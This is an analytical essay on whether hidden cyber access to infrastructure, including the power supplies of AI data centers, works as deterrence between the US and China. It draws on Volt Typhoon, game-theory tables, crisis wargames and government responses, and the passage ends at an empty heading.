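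Power grids, banks and telephone networks need accurate time, so access to China's national time center could help with sabotage. *China accuses US of cyber breaches at national time centre* (Lee, 2025) reports the Chinese ministry's warning that a serious breach could have disrupted all three. But that disruption was hypothetical, and the thefts the ministry described also fit ordinary spying. The American embassy declined to address the specific claims.

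Six months earlier, police in Harbin had put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list. The police accused the NSA of attacking essential industries during the Asian Winter Games in February 2025, Chen, Master and Lee report in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

Both accusations rest on the Chinese government's word, and Beijing had an interest in making them after years of American complaints about Volt Typhoon. They may still be true, since the Snowden documents showed that the NSA had hacked Chinese targets. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese leaders believe the accusations, but if they do, they have a reason to plant access whether or not the US ever prepared to sabotage anything.

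### Persistent engagement

Since 2018 the American military has followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, which means operating continuously in rivals' networks instead of waiting to respond to attacks. Its supporters argue that states hack each other constantly, so threatening to punish each intrusion is hopeless. They prefer to make hacking harder by exposing rivals' tools, breaking into their servers and forcing them to spend time on repairs. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, describe the aim as inhibiting rivals more than deterring them. The supporters still rely on ordinary deterrence, including conventional force, against cyberattacks as harmful as an armed attack.

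In 2018, for example, the US military overwhelmed the computers of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 US election. It did not need to threaten anyone's electricity to do this. Emily Goldman, a strategist at the NSA, made the general case for such operations at a NATO conference in May 2025, saying the US wanted to constrain opponents' "options before they act".

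Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of the scholars behind the doctrine, argue that constant contact need not provoke a larger conflict, because rivals learn which actions the other side will tolerate and mostly stay below the level of armed attack. Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that each side could instead see the other's operations as a reason to do more.

The argument for persistent engagement is much weaker when applied to planted access. Shutting down a hacker's server limits what the hacker can do next, but code planted in a Moscow substation does not stop Russian hackers from doing anything, except perhaps by making their government spend more on searching its own grid. The code works as a threat or as preparation for war. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, asked whether the operation described in the 2019 report followed the logic of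 persistent engagement or prepared the battlefield. If the newspaper's sources were right, it mostly prepared the battlefield.

The public record also doesn't settle whether the doctrine restrains rivals. Volt Typhoon kept its access in some American networks throughout the doctrine's first years and replaced the relays that the FBI took down. The doctrine therefore did not stop the group, but this does not show that it provoked the group. Lonergan and Poznansky warn that the US should expect a response in kind if it answers Chinese espionage with offensive operations.

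### Two ways to read the same choice

Suppose the US and China each decide whether to plant access in the other's AI data centers. The table gives made-up scores for the four possible outcomes, with the American score first and 4 as the best.

| | China refrains | China plants |
|---|---|---|
| US refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US plants | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China refrains from planting access, the US scores 4 by planting its own and 3 by refraining. If China plants, the US scores 2 by planting and 1 by refraining. Planting is better for the US either way, and the same goes for China, so both plant and score 2. Both would prefer the score of 3 they would get if both refrained, but neither can safely refrain without knowing what the other is doing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

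Verification could change the result, because the two countries make this choice repeatedly. Suppose leaders plan ten years ahead and both sides have agreed not to plant access. Each will plant its own as soon as it finds the other's. A state that cheats gains one point a year while its access stays hidden (4 instead of 3) and loses one point a year once the other side responds (2 instead of 3). Cheating leaves it better off only if the access stays hidden for more than five years. Volt Typhoon kept some of its footholds for at least five years, about the break-even point. If inspectors could find access within two years, the cheater would gain at most two points and lose at least eight.

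Suppose access on both sides keeps the peace because each government is more careful when it knows the other could shut down its data centers. The two countries might then score 5 each when both plant. Planting would still be the better choice whatever the other did, but now it would lead to the best outcome for both, so an agreement to refrain would make them worse off. Supporters of mutually assured disruption believe something like this about power grids.

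In both versions the US and China plant access, so seeing them do it does not show which version is right. This is partly why the US-Russia case is hard to interpret. Both countries apparently planted access and neither used it, which could mean that each was deterred by the other's access, or that they were stuck in a prisoner's dilemma but never came close to war.

Mutual access may prevent some attacks, but it may also cause others through misunderstanding, accidents and the pressure to strike before losing it. It is more likely to keep the peace if each side knows the other has access, expects that access to survive a search, and has enough to lose. Nuclear powers largely meet these conditions, since they can display missiles without losing them and hide submarines at sea. Hidden footholds meet the first two conditions poorly, because a victim that knows where one is can remove it. Lin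 suggests that this is less of a problem for a state with several ways into the same target. He inferred that the US had several ways into Russia's grid, since officials would have been foolish to let a newspaper reveal the only one.

### Unequal hostages

The table also assumes that the two countries have equally valuable things to lose, which is not true of AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. This five-to-one ratio is rough because the list covered only 10–20% of the world's total and was probably less complete for China. The estimate also predates many of the largest American sites now running.

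China would have to disable about 80% of American capacity to match the US, even if it lost none of its own. If each side destroyed capacity equal to 10% of the current world total, the US would keep 65% of that total and China 5%, and the US lead would grow from five to one to thirteen to one. Losing equal amounts would therefore hurt China more in relative terms, but if each side lost half its capacity, the ratio would not change.

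Total capacity matters less if one project is far ahead. China would not need to reach 80% of American computing power if a single company were about to build superintelligence at one site. American developers have concentrated a great deal of power in very large sites such as Colossus 2. China has spread much of its planned capacity over eight regions under a national program that began in 2022, and Chinese companies also rent AI chips in Southeast Asia. An American attack on those chips would be harder to justify because it would hit a third country's data center.

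This changes how China might rank the outcomes. If both countries refrain, the US probably keeps its lead. If both plant access, both projects slow down, as they did in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described. A government that expected to lose the race might prefer this slowdown to mutual restraint, in which case verification alone would not persuade it to refrain. The US would have to offer something else, such as limits on its own AI development.

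American data centers also use more electricity than Chinese ones. The International Energy Agency estimated that they accounted for about 45% of data center electricity use worldwide in 2024, and Chinese ones for about 25%. That works out to over 4% of all electricity used in the US and about 1% in China, which uses more than twice as much electricity overall. These figures include ordinary data centers as well as those for AI. American demand is also geographically concentrated, with data centers using about a quarter of Virginia's electricity.

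A data center's exposure depends more on its own substation than on its share of national demand, and most of all on how quickly its owner can replace broken equipment. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would meet about 80% of American demand for power transformers in 2025. China makes its own in large numbers, so a Chinese company could probably replace a wrecked transformer sooner than an American company could. But American export controls have limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, so a Chinese company that lost a building full of them would find them harder to replace.

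Grid defenses are harder to compare. Thousands of utilities, many of them small and poorly protected, run the American grid, but an intruder who breaks into one gains little access to the rest. In China, one state company runs the grid for most of the population. It can impose security rules that small American utilities would struggle to follow, but any system its regional networks share would be a more valuable target.

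Because of these differences, the US may respond to a Chinese foothold in its data centers by holding at risk something Beijing values more than its own data centers. Lonergan and Poznansky give the example of the Chinese government's control over information entering the country. Washington might consider a threat to that control proportionate, but China's leaders could see it as an attempt to weaken the Communist Party's hold on power and respond by planting access in targets that have nothing to do with AI.

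## The case that hidden access makes a poor threat

Skeptics argue that planted access is useful in a war but nearly useless as a threat, because a threat works only if the rival knows about it, and a rival that knows where the access is can remove it. A government can parade a missile through its capital and still have the missile afterwards. But if it tells a rival that its hackers are inside a particular data center's cooling controls, the rival's engineers will start searching those controls the same day, and the access may be gone within a week.

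The US Department of Defense came close to agreeing when it conceded in its 2023 cyber strategy that capabilities "held in reserve or employed in isolation render little deterrent effect on their own". Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), who quote this line in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, call the problem the signaling paradox and think AI is about to solve it.

### What a threat has to convey

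Coercion includes deterrence and compellence. Passchier (2020), writing in a Dutch military journal, lists four principles of coercion: costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. Borghard and Lonergan (2017) applied each to cyberattacks in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*.

Planted access does badly on most of the requirements for an effective threat. Imagine that China wants the US to halt a training run and has access to the pumps that cool the site. If China names the site, it loses the access. If it doesn't, the US has to decide whether to stop a major project because of an unspecified danger to an unspecified building. The US would also have to believe that the access works. China has probably never tested it, because a real test would stop the pumps. The operator may also have replaced the controllers since the access was planted.

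Reassurance may be the hardest part of the threat. If the Americans halt the run, they need to know that the Chinese hackers will leave the pumps alone. In 1962, American aircraft confirmed that Soviet missiles were leaving Cuba by photographing them on the decks of departing ships. The hackers can log out, but they can't prove that they have gone or that they kept no other way in, so the US would gain very little by giving in.

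The threatened damage may also be too small. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, compare a large cyber blackout with Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million Americans in 2012, some of them for weeks or months. About 50 of the 159 deaths in the US resulted from the long outages. They point out that even limited military operations can kill far more people. For an AI project, lost time is a better measure than deaths, and most cyberattacks would delay a training run by only hours or days.

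Borghard and Lonergan also stress how quickly access expires. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that a guided bomb might stay usable for 5 to 15 years, while his command's hacking capabilities "rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years". Volt Typhoon looks like a serious counterexample, since it kept some footholds for at least five years. This is probably because the group uses tools already on its victims' systems, which leaves little for an update to remove. Borghard and Lonergan accepted that states would plant access in advance, as Russia had, but expected defenders to keep discovering it before a crisis.

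Even access that survives until a crisis may be good for only one attack. A threat depends on the harm still to come. A bomber can return the next night, but hackers who shut down a data center's pumps have shown its engineers where to look. Borghard and Lonergan call this "use it and lose it". This makes the holder hesitate, because attacking means losing access it might need more later, along with the intelligence it was gathering through the same foothold. That partly offsets the "use it or lose it" pressure to attack before access is lost, which makes crises dangerous.

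The historical record mostly supports the skeptics. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviewed how states used cyber operations to coerce each other between 2000 and 2014. Disruption and espionage produced no visible change in the victim's behavior in the near term. Rivals occasionally made concessions, usually after the US had degraded their systems. But the study covered operations that states carried out, so it is weaker evidence about threats held in reserve. If a private threat had ever succeeded, neither government would have had much reason to reveal it.

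(Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan. She also co-wrote *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* and *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, so several of the best-known skeptical works reflect one scholar's thinking and should not count as independent opinions.)

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), attributes the weakness to how hackers work. He compares hacking to older forms of subversion, such as placing a spy in a factory to wreck its machines. Both secretly turn a victim's own system against it, so they depend on a system that someone else designed and can change.

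This forces hackers to trade off speed (how soon an operation takes effect), intensity (how much harm it does and to how many targets) and control (how well they can steer the result). Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes. Those who want a larger effect must get into more systems, which gives more victims a chance to notice. Stuxnet spread far beyond the Iranian enrichment plant it was built to sabotage, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it. Hackers who want both a large effect and tight control have to work very slowly.

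Maschmeyer tested this on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, where he counted five major disruptive cyber operations. He chose it because Russia was a leading cyber power attacking a much weaker country over many years, so the trade-offs were least likely to apply there. Interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports supported his theory.

Hackers who plant access are trying to get around the trade-off by doing the slow work in peacetime. Once they have mapped a substation and stolen the passwords, an attack could take minutes. Maschmeyer's argument still applies before and after the attack. The longer the hackers wait, the more chances defenders have to find them. In a summary for Lawfare, he notes that a victim who finds them can remove them fairly simply by canceling the stolen passwords, fixing the flaw and deleting any malware. The hackers then have to work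 slowly again.

Long-held access is more plausible in an AI data center's power supply than in the computers that train the models. An intruder cannot have had access for five years to a data center that opened last spring, and the owner will probably replace many of its chips and much of its software within a few years. The utility that supplies it changes much more slowly.

Jason Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If so, stopping a rival from building superintelligence is among the goals they suit least, because a government would have to succeed quickly.

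An article in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of US cyber operations to organization rather than technology. It argues that US Cyber Command inherited the NSA's patient habits, so operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. A better organized force might be faster, but it would still have no good way to show a rival what it could do.

### Preparation for war

If planted access makes a poor threat, China must want it for something else. Lonergan and Poznansky think Volt Typhoon is mainly "operational preparation of the environment", a military term for preparing a future battlefield. They recommend deterring the war itself, because China is unlikely to use the access without a war or a serious crisis. They argue that American officials who concentrate on hacking can lose sight of that goal.

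Lonergan and Poznansky sort China's possible wartime targets using a distinction from nuclear strategy. Counterforce targets include bases and the infrastructure that moves troops, while countervalue targets serve civilians. If Xi Jinping expected the US to fight for Taiwan and attacked the island anyway, he would have little reason to spare the ports and railways that American forces needed. Threats probably wouldn't stop him from attacking them, so the US should remove the malware and prepare backups.

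Lonergan and Poznansky think deterrence has a better chance of protecting civilian targets. The US could threaten equal harm to something Beijing values, but it would have to convince Beijing beforehand, so it would face the same secrecy problem that China does. China might also hold back for fear that blackouts would make Americans angry enough to demand a stronger response. Lonergan and Poznansky consider this as plausible as the opposite prediction, that fear of disruption at home would keep the US out.

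Ukraine is some evidence that disrupting civilian life can fail to coerce a government. Russian missiles and drones did far more damage to its power grid in the winter of 2022–23 than hackers ever had, and the government did not give in. But Ukrainians were defending their own country. Americans without heat would be deciding whether to fight for an island thousands of miles away, and some might well decide it wasn't worth it. Timing probably matters too. A blackout might strengthen the case for staying out if it came before the president had decided, but would probably weaken that case if it came after American sailors had died.

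Caracas briefly lost power in January 2026 as US forces went in to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bahrami and colleagues describe the blackout as a well-timed cyberattack, but add that special forces did the decisive work. The blackout was useful because it surprised the defenders, and a public warning would have removed that surprise. Skeptics expect access to be used this way, whether it was planted in advance or gained quickly.

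AI data centers do not fit clearly into either category. One that runs models for the armed forces would be a military target, and China would probably attack it if it could. One training next year's model would contribute nothing to a war this month. Under MAIM, though, the rival fears the training run itself, and there may be no war to deter. The closest equivalent to Lonergan and Poznansky's advice would be to reduce that fear, for example through talks about the project's purpose, and to make the site's work hard to stop.

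Their diagnosis allows for some threats. They write that China might disrupt American infrastructure to coerce as well as to slow the military. A government that has prepared for war can always tell its adversary about its preparations, and Chinese officials seem to have done so at least once.

### The Geneva meeting

In December 2024, officials from the outgoing Biden administration met Chinese officials behind closed doors in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal reported the following April that the Chinese side had linked years of hacks of American ports, water utilities, airports and other targets to growing US support for Taiwan. According to Taiwan News, Wang Lei, a senior Chinese cyber official, made the remarks. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* says they startled the Americans, who were used to hearing their counterparts blame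 a criminal gang or accuse the US of imagining things.

The headlines overstated the story. SecurityWeek ran *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, but Wang did not say that China was responsible. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation, though apparently not all, took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

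The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the ones it described were American. No transcript is public. A reader of Schneier's blog linked to an article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, with a headline in which China's foreign ministry calls the report a "distortion of facts". The report could still be accurate, since governments often deny in public what they have hinted at in private. But officials who already believed China was behind the hacking may have heard what they expected to hear.

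If they understood Wang correctly, China got around the secrecy problem with a lot of help from the US. American agencies had been describing Volt Typhoon in public for about a year and a half. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, had told Congress that it could endanger American lives by disrupting pipelines and polluting water supplies. In the same month as the meeting, Mike Waltz, Trump's incoming national security adviser, said on television that the hackers were "putting cyber time bombs on our infrastructure". China had never said anything so vivid. Wang did not need to name any utility, because the US had already publicized the threat and he only had to explain what it was about.

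China probably did not plan it this way, given how hard the group worked to stay hidden. Publicity also hurt the operation, because each American warning showed more defenders what to look for. A state with access to an AI company might get no such publicity. The company could find the hackers, remove them and tell only a few officials, and the rest of the government would never feel threatened.

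The message does seem to have reached Washington, since the Biden White House and Trump's transition team both received briefings on the meeting. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that Beijing may have thought the new administration needed a more direct signal about the stakes over Taiwan.

American policy on Taiwan did not visibly soften over the following year. Biden approved about $571 million in military aid for the island the month of the meeting. Trump reportedly held back a smaller aid package in the summer of 2025, during trade talks with Beijing, but that December his administration announced arms sales worth about $11 billion. No public evidence connects any of these decisions to Volt Typhoon. They are also a weak test of the warning, because the Americans understood it to be about joining a war, and no such war has happened. The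 Geneva meeting shows that a government can hint at planted access without losing all of it, but not that the hint changed anything.

### Signaling without giving the access away

General hints, like Wang's, rely on the victim being unable to rule out hidden access. Volt Typhoon erased or altered logs in several of the intrusions that investigators examined, according to Help Net Security, so a company that has found one foothold may never learn whether there was another, and that doubt helps the holder. But Russia could hint that it was inside an American data center without having hacked anything, and Washington would have no way to tell the difference. A vague hint is therefore about as credible as the state's reputation for hacking. China's reputation is considerable in utilities and largely untested in AI clusters.

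Another option is to attack something minor. The best example comes from Iran, where hackers disabled about 80% of the country's roughly 4,300 gas stations in October 2021. In December 2023, after Iran had two years to improve its defenses, they disabled about 70% of the stations. They said they could have disabled all of them but chose not to. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both attacks to Israel and compare the repeat to a nuclear power's ability to strike a second time.

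This is good evidence that an attacker can demonstrate a threat without using it up, but poor evidence that the threat worked, since Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, four months after the second attack.

A demonstration attack on AI data centers would be harder to stage. If hackers stopped the cooling at a small commercial data center for an hour, the owner would probably assume a pump had failed. The attacking state would have to admit to the attack to make its point. Success at a small site would also prove little about whether an attack would work at a large one, because hackers usually have to tailor an attack on industrial equipment to the particular machines and settings.

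A state could also hold so many footholds that losing a few would not matter. If each has a one-in-five chance of surviving a search, a state with ten of them has an 89% chance of keeping at least one. This assumes that defenders must find each one separately. If all ten depend on the same stolen login, a single discovery removes them all.

Having many footholds helps China much more in threatening a country than in threatening a company. China could punish the US with a blackout somewhere even if only some of its footholds survived. But to stop a company that could carry on training at any of four sites, it would need working access at all four. Even if each site's foothold had an independent 80% chance of surviving, the chance that all four survived would be only 41%.

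Chinese hacking campaigns have repeatedly recovered from exposure. Silent Train's operators could replace a chain of hijacked devices in under two minutes. The part of the KV botnet that scanned for targets survived the FBI's operation against the rest, and ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet* reports that it has since doubled in size to about 1,500 devices. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) reports that LapDogs, a relay network that other Chinese groups use, was running on new servers within a month of its old ones going offline. Researchers had already exposed it twice, and two of them found it a third time because the operators had reused a file name. In Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024), an executive at the security company SecurityScorecard said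 Volt Typhoon "digs in even deeper when exposed".

Hackers who can quickly rebuild a relay network may not be able to get back into a utility as quickly after being thrown out. The closest evidence on footholds is that Volt Typhoon repeatedly returns to the same victims to renew its stolen passwords. The campaign can clearly survive the loss of individual devices and probably of individual victims, so China could keep up a general threat to American infrastructure through many evictions. But a threat to one AI project depends on a handful of footholds, and nothing in the public record suggests that hackers could replace those in days.

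### AI tools and the life of a foothold

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the signaling paradox exists only because hackers have a limited number of ways in. An AI system that kept finding new flaws, writing new attacks and watching the target for changes would always have another way in. A state could then reveal or even demonstrate one method, and its rival would still have to fear the next. The state would publicize the system and keep only its latest findings secret.

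The same tools help defenders. Bahrami and colleagues report that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted, up from 37% a year earlier. They patched 68% of the planted flaws. A Google system also found a real flaw that attackers were about to exploit, and it was repaired 48 hours after discovery. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. A list of such flaws could help attackers as well as defenders.

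Bahrami and colleagues think AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything, and compliance and purchasing rules make companies slow to adopt new security tools. This is plausible, but two of the five researchers work for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking tools, and two for Cisco, which sells security products. The researchers acknowledge that no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI is publicly known. They infer that AI helped Israel keep dormant access across many Iranian industries, mainly because people could not have tracked so many password changes and updates, but a large enough staff might have managed it.

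The effect on a threat depends on how long access lasts compared with how long it takes to regain. The table starts from Nakasone's figure of six months, which was about tools rather than access, and from the nine months that Volt Typhoon took to reach the edge of a water utility's operational systems. The other figures are invented.

| | Access lasts | Time to get back in | Share of the time it is available |
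|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 months | 9 months | 40% |
| AI makes both sides three times as fast | 2 months | 3 months | 40% |
| AI helps only the intruder | 6 months | 1 month | 86% |
| AI helps only the defender | 1 month | 9 months | 10% |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the share does not change, even though individual footholds disappear three times as fast. But a crisis may last only two weeks, and in every row an intruder evicted on the first day gets back in too late. The secrecy problem would largely disappear only if the holder could regain access within days, because it could then make threats openly and would have much less reason to strike early. No public evidence shows that any state can regain access that quickly to well-defended equipment.

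Bug-finding tools also affect whether intruders can get in more than whether they can stay. Fixing a flaw does not remove an intruder who is using a valid password. To catch that intruder, defenders need software that detects unusual activity on administrator accounts, which is difficult when the intruder does only what administrators normally do. Fixes can even help attackers for a while. Black Lotus Labs saw the KV botnet's surviving scanning network increase its searches for equipment made by Fortinet, a network security company, immediately after a new flaw was disclosed, presumably to find devices that had not yet been updated.

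AI companies will probably be among the first to use the best defensive tools, and they can update most of their software quickly. A small utility may have to shut down equipment to update it, and may wait months to do so. If AI shortens how long hidden access lasts mainly where defenders are rich and fast, a state that wants lasting leverage over an AI project will find it easier to keep access to the local power company than to the data center. An attack on the power company would also be more likely to harm the public.

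## How governments have reacted when access was found

The dispute over whether planted access deters or endangers depends partly on whether a government that finds a rival's access sees routine spying or an attack about to begin. The American response to Volt Typhoon falls somewhere in between. Since February 2024, officials have described the access as preparation for a possible war, but they have responded mostly with the tools they use against spies and criminals.

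### The American response to Volt Typhoon

Public warnings have been the most common response. Six weeks after the joint advisory, CISA (2024) and its partners published a fact sheet for infrastructure executives. In *Senator Vance Letter to CISA 5.10* (2024), JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio and now vice president, asked CISA how the group had got in, why CISA had gone public and how many organizations in each sector the group had reached. The warnings have continued since. In December 2025 an official from the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory told a House subcommittee that Chinese hackers were already in position to attack the grid, according to The Washington Times (2025).

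CISA also sent its own specialists to look for the intruders. CISA's *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* quotes Mark Green, then chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who said the team had "saved millions of Americans from a devastating series of cyberattacks". Green spoke as if an attack had been about to happen, but the agencies had reported only preparations for one.

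Prosecutors have targeted the hackers' equipment. The takedown of the KV botnet hit Volt Typhoon's relays, and two later operations, both described by CyberScoop, hit other Chinese hackers. In early 2025 officials removed malware called PlugX from thousands of American computers. In August 2026 they seized three internet domains, which cut off QTFY, the group that had breached the national laboratories, from its main scanning and relay platforms. An assistant attorney general called the seizures "going on the offensive", but they took away some of the group's tools and were far from a counterattack.

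Sanctions and indictments have mostly targeted groups other than Volt Typhoon, and none is publicly known to name a Volt Typhoon member. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies, one over Flax Typhoon and the other over Salt Typhoon. That March, prosecutors charged Chinese hackers for hire whose targets included the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Treasury and news organizations critical of China. The Cipher Brief's *Defending Against a Digital Storm* notes that on the same day, a House committee held a hearing on how to deter Beijing's hacking.

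Sanctions and indictments may have little effect. In *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024), Cary says that Volt Typhoon is probably a unit of China's military, whose job is to give leaders options. Sanctions can hurt a contractor that wants foreign customers, but a military unit has no such customers to lose. Even contractors seem unbothered by indictments, and Cary points to leaked chats in which staff at i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, bragged about American indictments.

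Diplomats have raised the subject in private. Biden complained to Xi about attacks on civilian infrastructure when they met in Lima in November 2024, a few weeks before the Geneva meeting. In June 2025, when a Fox News interviewer brought up Chinese hacking of American telephone companies, Trump replied that the US did such things to China as well, and that this was how the world worked. The Financial Times reported that December that his administration had shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce.

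Others have wanted a harsher response. Mike Waltz made his remark about "time bombs" while arguing that the US should go on the offensive and impose harsher consequences. A draft of the annual defense bill directed the defense secretary to write a strategy for deterring cyberattacks, especially on infrastructure that the military depends on. The Washington Times (2026) complained in May that the attacks had continued "with little or no response" from Congress or several administrations. That is unfair to the people who evicted the hackers, but it's a reasonable description of the punishment, since no military reprisal is publicly known.

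One explanation for this kind of restraint, given in *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a report from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, is that governments rarely punish espionage harshly because they spy too and don't want the same punishment in return. This fits Trump's answer well, but it fits Volt Typhoon only if American officials treat planted access as spying when they choose a punishment, whatever they call it in advisories. A simpler possibility is that nobody had thought of a punishment that would make China stop and be worth the trouble.

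### Silent Train and the November outages

Black Lotus Labs privately warned victims of Silent Train for three years before it published its report. For most of that time, a discovery led to an investigation inside one organization and was not made public. Horka, the lead researcher, told McLaughlin that publishing was like dropping a rock in a still pond and that "we're going to see what happens."

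Little happened publicly in the first month, and no reprisal or new sanction is known to have followed. In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a defensive program that includes modernizing federal computer systems, though by then officials had a more pressing reason to talk about infrastructure.

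Earlier that month, a run of technical failures had grounded flights across the country, interrupted Microsoft's services and caused trouble at banks. Officials did not mistake these accidents for sabotage, even though news had broken about two weeks earlier that Chinese hackers had targeted hundreds of organizations, including some in aviation. On 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate, caused by maintenance, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration had traced one nationwide halt to newly installed routers that flooded its network.

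Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, said so many outages within a few days were "too coincidental". He wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December.

Clayton's statement is encouraging because American officials reached a view in about a week, while Spain's government took seven weeks. But this was an easy test, since ordinary engineering records could explain at least some of the failures and China was not threatening anyone at the time. Trump landed in China on the day Clayton testified, ahead of a meeting with Xi and Putin, according to WFTV's *Congress grills Mullin on flight disruptions, his football trip and immigration*. An administration in that position has good reason to want a mundane explanation, which in this case was probably also the true one.

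Future tests may come more often, because each hurried fix could cause an accidental failure at a bad time. Clayton said that companies were patching and upgrading their systems faster, and two unnamed people told the trade publication Nextgov that most of the outages seemed to come from a rush to fix flaws with AI.

### Why peacetime calm is weak evidence

Volt Typhoon's victims found the intrusions when a war between the US and China seemed unlikely. A government that is calm about such a discovery in peacetime could be alarmed by an identical one in a crisis. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the president's advisers think there is a 1% chance that China will attack within a month, and then a utility finds Chinese hackers in its control systems. Suppose also that such a find is three times as likely if an attack is coming, because the hackers would be busier and easier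 to notice. The chance of an attack rises to about 3%, which is a reason to call the FBI. If China is already blockading Taiwan and the advisers start from 30%, the same find raises the chance to 56%.

The factor of three matters as much as the starting point. If China keeps its access all the time, defenders who search equally hard are about as likely to find it in a quiet month as on the eve of war, so finding it should not change anyone's estimate of whether war is near. Years of publicity about Volt Typhoon may therefore have made the next discovery of such access in a utility less alarming. AI data centers have no comparable history, so officials who found the first known case in one would have little idea what was normal.

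The agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption nine months after Microsoft's first report. That gave them time to check what the hackers had taken, compare victims and agree on wording with four allied governments. During a blockade, the president might want an answer the same day. Cary warns that analysts can misread even evidence that builds up over months. He suggests that hackers who broke in and did nothing for months, whom people tend to call patient, may just have been waiting for another department to process their paperwork.

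### What players do in a crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports the best experiment on hidden access, a wargame with 580 players. Groups of players acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber exploit that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own command system was vulnerable to one. This let them compare what groups did in four versions of the crisis.

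Groups that knew their own nuclear command was vulnerable did not rush to fire their weapons before they could lose control of them, which is evidence against the worst form of use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The researchers worried more about the groups with an exploit, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability also pushed groups towards letting lower commanders or automatic systems decide on a launch, which makes an accident more likely.

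So the danger in the game came more from players who were confident in their access than from frightened victims. This matters for the earlier argument that a leader will use access early only if it seems very valuable, because players who had never tested their exploit thought it was. Real leaders may be more careful, since they would face consequences that players do not. Cary believes that states with serious hacking programs treat interference with nuclear command as an absolute red line, though he notes that he has no access to secret intelligence.

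Schneider's earlier review of American strategic wargames from 2011 to 2016 also found restraint. Players hesitated to use cyberattacks during a crisis and tended not to escalate when the other side used them.

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider surveyed Americans about scenarios in which the attacker used a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the damage to be comparable. This is good evidence about how voters might react if a cyberattack shut down a data center. But the attacks in these scenarios had already happened. When a foothold is found, a handful of officials with classified briefings will have to decide what to do about damage that may never come.

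Another set of three wargames, apparently run by CSIS, put participants through simultaneous crises at home and abroad. According to the Republic of Agora (2025), which reposted the results, participants agreed that domestic recovery had to come first, though in the China scenario they were eager to hand that job to domestic agencies. They disagreed about whether the US needed to retaliate sharply to reassure its own public. One participant wanted a visible response because "nobody's gonna know about it" if the response is covert. This makes it harder for governments to keep a sabotage contest quiet, since a covert response may avoid escalation abroad but look weak at home.

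Some of these findings should apply to AI data centers. An outage at a training site would probably kill nobody, so the public and most officials should be even less supportive of a military response than they were in the survey. A state with hidden access to a rival's cooling pumps should also be overconfident, as the players with an exploit were, because it has just as little chance to test its access.

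These findings may not apply to AI because the stakes may be different. No group in these studies was defending a project that it expected to decide the balance of power. The nuclear game comes closest, because a country that loses control of its nuclear weapons could lose everything, and it is mildly reassuring that the vulnerable groups in that game stayed calm. But their weapons already existed and only had to survive the crisis. A government racing for superintelligence could lose its chance by falling a few months behind, so it might see even a temporary delay as a disaster.

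### Games that involve AI

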